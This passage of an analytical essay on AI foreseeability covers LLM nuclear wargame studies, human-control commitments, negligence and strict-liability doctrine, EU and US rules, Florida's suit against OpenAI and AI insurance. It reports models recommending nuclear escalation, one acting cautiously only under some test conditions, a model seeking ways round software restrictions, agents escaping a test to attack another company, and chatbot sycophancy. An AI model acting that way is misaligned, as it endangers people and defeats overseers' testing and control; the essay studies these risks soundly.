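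False warnings are a foreseeable kind of failure because they have happened before. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more than five missiles.

His reasoning depended on what he believed about the enemy as well as on the alarm. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and averages one false alarm every ten years. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year, about 99% of alarms will be false. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1% in a given week, an alarm that week is about 84% likely to be real. AI could make leaders safer by reducing false alarms. But even an AI adviser with no connection to the warning system could make a false alarm more dangerous by persuading them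 that an attack was likely.

### What the wargames found

Researchers have had language models play wargames to see what an AI adviser might recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight countries over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries and chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times.

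All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps with no reliable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began peacefully, about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear attacks, an average of 1.2 per game because each game contained hundreds of actions. A version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models safer and more obedient chose nuclear attack in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept, and companies have long since replaced all of these models.

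In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in 21 games. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

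In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and the other two times the simulated accidents turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats usually failed to calm opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

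GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it escalated sharply when a deadline meant certain defeat. A tester who saw only the games without a deadline would have thought it was a cautious adviser.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, asked eight models for single decisions instead of having them play long games. It collected about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

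*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario where a country could win outright by launching a nuclear weapon at an opponent that had none. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 trials in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most trials in every language.

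All three of the 2026 studies included GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win a long crisis against another model or itself | 17% of the time without a deadline, always with one |
| Touchent | Make one move, with a launch guaranteeing victory | 93–100% of trials |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a realistic crisis, with no victory to win | Under 2% of answers |

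### From a game to a government

The differences suggest that the rules of a game strongly influence how far a model escalates. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The models were therefore partly responding to the game's incentives. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two nuclear powers repeatedly avoided war. Neither side launched nuclear weapons until League and Dawson gave one of them the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot separate the effect of the goal from a model's own tendencies.

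Even a perfect record of how models behave in games would not show how a state would use their advice. A model's recommendation leads to war only if officials ask for it and pass it on, a leader accepts it, and the armed forces carry out the order. Any of these people can object, and a war could kill their families and destroy their cities. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so nobody knows whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often in the same scenarios.

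On the other hand, Rivera and colleagues warn that busy decision-makers may come to follow an AI's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice. The models' inconsistency is also a reason for caution, however realistic the games are. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

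Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames with language models are useful for exposing failures, but that no government should base plans or policy on such a wargame without a safety case that others can audit. To measure how AI advice affects escalation, researchers could run a human wargame, similar to the uplift trials in biology, in which only some officials have an AI adviser.

### Promises of human control

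In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind. The promise covers the decision but not the analysis behind it, so it is easy to keep in a narrow sense. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

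American legislators have tried to make human control over nuclear weapons a legal requirement. A bill introduced in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not become law. In its annual defence act of December 2024, Congress adopted a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

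By late 2026, specialists were asking governments for more concrete measures. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that governments were already integrating AI into nuclear systems without adequate guardrails, and called for safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that countries need agreements to turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

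Some incentives work against such agreements. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a launch, but an automated system could launch without that order. A government might therefore gain from appearing to give up the control it has promised to keep.

### Whether a human is a real check

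A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take much less. After officers detect a launch and brief the president, there may be only minutes left to decide how to respond. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that AI could magnify leaders' psychological blind spots, speed up escalation and flood them with information. In that case, a human would still make the decision but might not have the time or evidence to disagree with the AI.

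Petrov rejected a computer's false warning, but the crew of an American Patriot missile battery accepted one in 2003, during the Iraq war. Their system had mistaken a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile, and they shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Petrov had a reason, independent of the computer, to doubt its warning. A commander who gets all their information through one AI system may have no such reason.

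Governments can therefore strengthen the human check without predicting how an AI system will fail. American warning crews look for confirmation from both satellites and radar, which protects against a fault in either one. The protection is much weaker if a single AI system interprets both, but keeping the two analyses separate would preserve it. Leaders can also give themselves more time to decide. If a country's submarines would survive an attack, its leader can wait for proof instead of launching before the first warhead lands. Trading halts similarly give people time to think.

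### What governments keep secret

The danger that AI helps someone obtain a nuclear weapon is more predictable than the danger from its use in military advice and early warning, because making a weapon requires material that governments can count, guard and inspect. Control over that material lies mainly with the people who run the facilities that hold it, though AI companies can add a second layer by watching for suspicious users. People can foresee that a military AI system might raise a false alarm or make a reckless recommendation, but they cannot foresee the crisis in which the error will matter. Governments and armed forces can limit this danger because they decide what AI may tell a leader and how long the leader has to check it. There would be little chance of recovery after a nuclear exchange, so these controls have to prevent one.

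The evidence needed to judge either danger is largely secret. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that an American presidential memorandum of October 2024 called for AI safety tests in classified settings. Publishing what the NNSA learned from testing Claude could help someone build a weapon, so outsiders have to trust the agency and Anthropic. The public also does not know which AI systems nuclear forces use, how often warning systems now raise false alarms, or whether officers ever overrule them.

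Governments could safely publish the number of serious false alarms each year and confirm that independent reviewers with security clearance had examined any AI in the chain of command. Legislators with clearance could check whether warning crews practise rejecting mistaken AI assessments, and how often they succeed. If crews nearly always accepted the AI's mistakes in these exercises, a promise of human control would offer little protection, even if a person still gave every order.

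## How courts, lawmakers and insurers judge foreseeability

Courts, lawmakers and insurers have to judge foreseeability before researchers agree on how predictable AI is. A court must decide who pays for harm that has already happened. A legislature must decide which dangers companies have to look for, and an insurer must set a premium or refuse coverage.

### Negligence

People who harm others by failing to take reasonable care are negligent, and courts can make them pay compensation. How much care is reasonable depends on how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and what it would have cost to prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

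B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm, and a safeguard costing £30,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The safeguard prevents an expected £80,000 of harm a year, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. Courts rarely have such figures, but they weigh the same things.

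The defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, though not how it would come about. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps inside. It fell down the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled in his favour in 1963 because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could foresee the explosion.

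A year later, the English Court of Appeal ruled against a factory worker who had also been burned. A colleague had knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. OpenAI could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face if the description is "an AI agent gets out of a test and attacks another company", but perhaps nobody could have foreseen it if the description is "hundreds of agents cooperate to find out how a test is scored". The law has no formula for choosing between such descriptions.

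### Rane's proposal

Sunayana Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), argues that the people best able to foresee harm from AI have the least reason to try. Users cannot foresee it because AI fails in ways that people do not. One image-recognition system seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, which appeared in most of its pictures of wolves. Chatbots make this worse by sounding human, so people credit them with human common sense. Developers could discover many of these failures by testing, but they gain little from looking for them or publishing what they find.

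Rane wants regulators and courts to start from four presumptions.

1. People will wrongly attribute human qualities to AI systems, including a human understanding of cause and effect.
2. Developers need incentives to test for safety and share the results.
3. AI behaves differently from people and less predictably.
4. AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm someone.

The first two are for regulators and the others are for courts. A company could rebut a presumption by publishing a full analysis of how its system behaves, having outsiders test the system on a representative range of real uses, and letting them check the data and code. It would also need a new review whenever someone used the system for a new purpose.

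Her main test case is a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, as an Uber test car did in Arizona in 2018. The pedestrian was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Under the first presumption, she had no duty to anticipate that a computer might be driving, or that it might not account for jaywalking. Under the third, Uber could not defend itself by saying that the car usually drove like a person. It would have to produce evidence of what it had tested.

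Ordinary negligence law could have reached much the same result. Rane writes that the precise cause of the crash is still unclear, but American accident investigators published many details in 2019. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for jaywalkers. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and the employee meant to supervise was looking at her phone. People cross roads in the wrong place every day, so a court could find this kind of accident foreseeable without a new presumption.

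The presumption would matter more in Rane's imaginary variation, in which the car fails to recognise only red-haired jaywalkers. A company might never think to test for hair colour, and it could not test every other characteristic either. Nobody can publish the "full scope" of a general-purpose system's behaviour, so if courts took that requirement literally, no company could rebut the presumption and developers would be liable however careful they had been. If courts instead required only a reasonable amount of testing, they would in effect be applying negligence, except that the company would have to prove it had been careful. That change in the burden of proof is still useful when the company holds all the records.

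Rane also expects companies to share test results because disclosing a danger makes it more foreseeable to others, which would reduce the companies' own responsibility. This reasoning makes sense if the information goes to a regulator, who could keep the cars away from busy streets, but much less sense for a pedestrian, who cannot read a safety report before crossing the road. A company that knows its car may not stop for a pedestrian should fix the car or keep it off the road.

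She does not apply the fourth presumption to the car, although a car can kill. If applied, it would ban self-driving cars until their makers rebutted it. The ban would save lives only if the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, and road crashes already kill more than a million people a year. A presumption against AI in dangerous work should take account of the danger from whatever the AI replaces.

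Some of Rane's evidence is weaker than she suggests. She says the jury in a recent case about Tesla's Autopilot was unconvinced by the company's attempt to blame the driver, but the jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla. She also says the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no analysis of how their systems could go wrong. Yet in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI disclosed how often the model looked for ways round software restrictions. Her argument would be stronger if she said that developers choose what to test and which results to publish.

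### Strict liability

For a few activities, taking reasonable care is not enough to avoid liability. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if it did everything properly. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, calls such an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

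In the earlier example, the safeguard left a 0.2% chance of £10 million of harm, or £20,000 a year on average. Under negligence law, the victims bear that loss. Under strict liability, the company bears it, which gives it a reason to look for better safeguards or do less of the activity. Neither rule depends on intent, unlike many laws against market manipulation.

Under the Restatement's test, evidence that nobody can fully control a danger helps the victim, because it shows that the risk remains despite reasonable care. But the company benefits if the evidence shows that nobody could have foreseen the danger. An advocate would therefore undermine the case for strict liability by telling a court that AI harms are both unpredictable and uncontrollable. The better argument is that people know what kind of harm to expect but cannot reliably prevent it.

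In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, points out that developers describe their own models as increasingly good at hacking and their guardrails as imperfect. He suggests that a victim should be able to recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. Judges and juries would then not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

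Porcaro's main example does not fit the test very well. He calls OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face a perfect case, but he also says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. Leaving safeguards off is evidence of negligence, whereas strict liability covers the danger that remains after a company has been careful. A better example would be a break-in by agents that the developer had monitored closely and contained as well as anyone knew how.

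Porcaro acknowledges another difficulty. The doctrine has traditionally covered injury and property damage, but the agents copied data. He thinks courts might stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could change the law.

Common use could also keep a court from classifying chatbots as abnormally dangerous. The Restatement's commentary treats the transmission of electricity as common, even though few companies do it, because the wires reach most homes. A court could reason the same way about chatbots, since more than a billion people use AI. It could more easily classify a narrower activity as abnormally dangerous, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, which would leave out a shopkeeper who uses the same model to write advertisements.

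### European rules

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from proper use, once its rules for those systems take effect. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, the maker of a tool for ranking job applicants would have to consider that a manager might use it to choose whom to dismiss, but would not have to predict which manager would do so or when.

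Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies them lists four kinds of danger that developers should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Listing the dangers makes the assessments easier to check, but the list may be incomplete, so developers that sign the code also agree to look for others.

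The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if it seems likely.

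The manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This rule comes closer than any other to testing whether a harm was scientifically unpredictable. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that an earlier version of the defence depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was normal in the industry. One of the court's advisers suggested that a study published only in Chinese, in a regional journal in Manchuria, might not count as accessible to a European manufacturer.

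The defence does not cover a known type of defect, even if nobody can detect it in a particular item. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a mineral-water bottle that had burst and injured a child. The manufacturer argued that no inspection could have found the fine crack in that bottle. The court rejected the defence because bottlers already knew that such cracks occurred. Like Frank Knight's champagne producer, they knew that some bottles would burst but not which ones. An English court reached a similar conclusion in 2001 about blood infected with hepatitis C, which was a known danger even when no test could detect it in an individual bag.

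By the same reasoning, a company could not use the defence when its chatbot invents a fact, because it is well known that chatbots do this. The defence might have a better chance with emergent misalignment, a side effect of training a model on insecure code. Before researchers reported the effect in February 2025, a company that sold such a model could have argued that nobody knew to look for it.

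The new directive limits that argument by also counting knowledge that becomes available while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that hosts and updates its own model still controls it after release, so it has to keep up with research. A developer that publishes a model's weights and never updates them has less control. The directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

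Countries also differ over the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it for any product. Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France for products made from the human body. The new directive lets member states keep such exclusions and, under certain conditions, add others for particular kinds of product. Someone harmed by an undiscoverable fault could therefore get compensation in one country but not in another.

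### What two American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and models that evade their developer's or user's control.

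New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires much the same of large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Neither law makes a developer compensate victims. But a company that has published its assessment of a danger will find it harder to persuade a court that the danger was unforeseeable.

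Because of the threshold, a product that contributed to 1,000 deaths in 1,000 separate incidents would not meet California's definition. Families, or a state acting on the public's behalf, would have to rely on ordinary lawsuits.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and killings, made some teenagers dependent on it and weakened users' ability to think for themselves. One case it describes is an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The gunman allegedly used ChatGPT while preparing the attack.

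The state argues that OpenAI was negligent, that ChatGPT is a defective product and that the harm was foreseeable. Much of its evidence concerns what the company already knew. The complaint says that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week so that it could release the model a day before a Google announcement, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It also quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true or make OpenAI liable.

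The 2023 report is the most relevant to the shooting because it describes the same kind of harm, though it doesn't cover how often the model would give such advice or whether anyone would act on it. The complaint also quotes Altman's 2015 remarks that AI might end the world, but these are much weaker evidence because a person can fear human extinction without having any idea that a chatbot might encourage a lonely teenager to harm himself.

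The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and links the model to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to it at length. The quotation does not show prior knowledge, because it describes an update that OpenAI released after both his death and the Florida State University shooting, and withdrew in late April 2025. Earlier versions may also have been too agreeable, but Florida would need records of earlier staff discussions of sycophancy to show what the company knew before the deaths.

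In three other suits over the shooting, OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The claim that ChatGPT is not a product would fail under the new EU directive, but no equivalent American statute settles the question. The argument about factual information has some force, since a library isn't liable for what its readers do, but a chatbot responds to one person and may have a record of that person describing a plan.

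American law sometimes requires people to protect others from a third party. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, which Rane discusses, California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A therapist knows the patient and can judge whether a threat is real. An AI company would have to find the few real threats among millions of conversations, including those with novelists and angry people who will never hurt anyone. A duty to act on threats the company has already identified would be easier to justify than a duty to find every one.

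In September, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state went well beyond seeking compensation and asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. To assess foreseeability for this request, the court would have to judge whether models that do not yet exist are likely to cause harm, which is much harder than deciding whether OpenAI ignored warnings about an old one.

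### What insurers will and will not cover

Insurers have to back their judgement with money. If they can estimate how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, they should be willing to sell cover at some price. Their decisions in 2025 and 2026 suggest they can make these estimates for some AI products but not others.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add them to a business's general liability policy, which pays for harm to other people. W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy that removes coverage for almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses.

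| Company | Position | What it says about the risk or the price |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | Sought permission for exclusions but said it had no plans to use them | Claims from generative AI will probably become more common |
| Mosaic | Covers some software that uses AI, but not large language models | Language models are "too much of a black box" |
| Munich Re | Has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 | Estimates the chance of failure by testing the particular system |
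| Armilla | Has sold cover backed by Lloyd's of London insurers since 2025 | Tests the model first, then pays if its performance falls well below the original level |

The companies that sell cover can measure what they are insuring. If a chatbot answers 95% of a shop's customer questions correctly, an insurer can estimate the chance that the figure will fall to 85% and what the extra mistakes would cost. That insurers sell such cover is good evidence that ordinary errors by a narrow-purpose product are a risk in Knight's sense.

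Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. At $1 million each, those losses would total $10 billion.

However, a refusal to insure does not prove that a danger is unpredictable. Engineers have studied nuclear accidents for decades, but home insurance policies normally exclude them because one accident could damage thousands of homes. American nuclear operators have insurance only because they share the cost through an industry pool and Congress limits how much they can owe. An insurer may also exclude AI from an ordinary policy to charge separately for AI coverage.

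An insurer can sell a policy without understanding the danger, because the policy's limits cap its losses. If it promises at most $5 million to each of 20 customers, it cannot lose more than $100 million, however bad its estimate of the risk is. The limits on a policy are therefore as informative as the price. An insurer that offered high limits to many customers of the same AI provider would show much more confidence in its estimates.

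### What a finding of foreseeability means

In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. Two days later, sparks from welding at a wharf set the oil alight, and the fire damaged the wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owners sued and lost, because the courts found that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. The owners of the damaged ships later sued separately and won, because the judges in their case found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have foreseen a small risk of fire and could easily have stopped the leak.

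The oil was equally flammable in both cases, but the evidence was different. The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, since their own workers had carried on welding. If the owners had shown that the engineer should have known of the danger, he could have replied that they should have known too, and at that time a claimant who was even partly to blame recovered nothing.

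When a court finds a harm foreseeable, it decides that someone should have guarded against that kind of harm. It can do so even if the harm was very unlikely and no expert could have predicted when or how often it would happen. A finding that a harm was unforeseeable may reflect what the parties chose to argue, or how much one of them could afford to spend on experts.

Some legal scholars go further and say that judges first decide who deserves the blame and then call the harm foreseeable. Rane cites psychological research that makes this plausible. People rated a harm as more foreseeable if the victim was a child or had a disability. She does not consider this mixture of moral and factual judgement a defect, because the law has to assign responsibility somehow. But it makes a verdict about an AI company an unreliable measure of how predictable its models are, particularly when the victims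 are children.

The evidence a lawsuit uncovers can still reveal more about what was foreseeable than its verdict does. In the Autopilot case, Tesla long said it did not have the data that would explain the crash, until an expert working for the victims recovered it. If Florida's case goes to trial, OpenAI's internal records could show what the company tested before each release, what it found and who knew about the findings.
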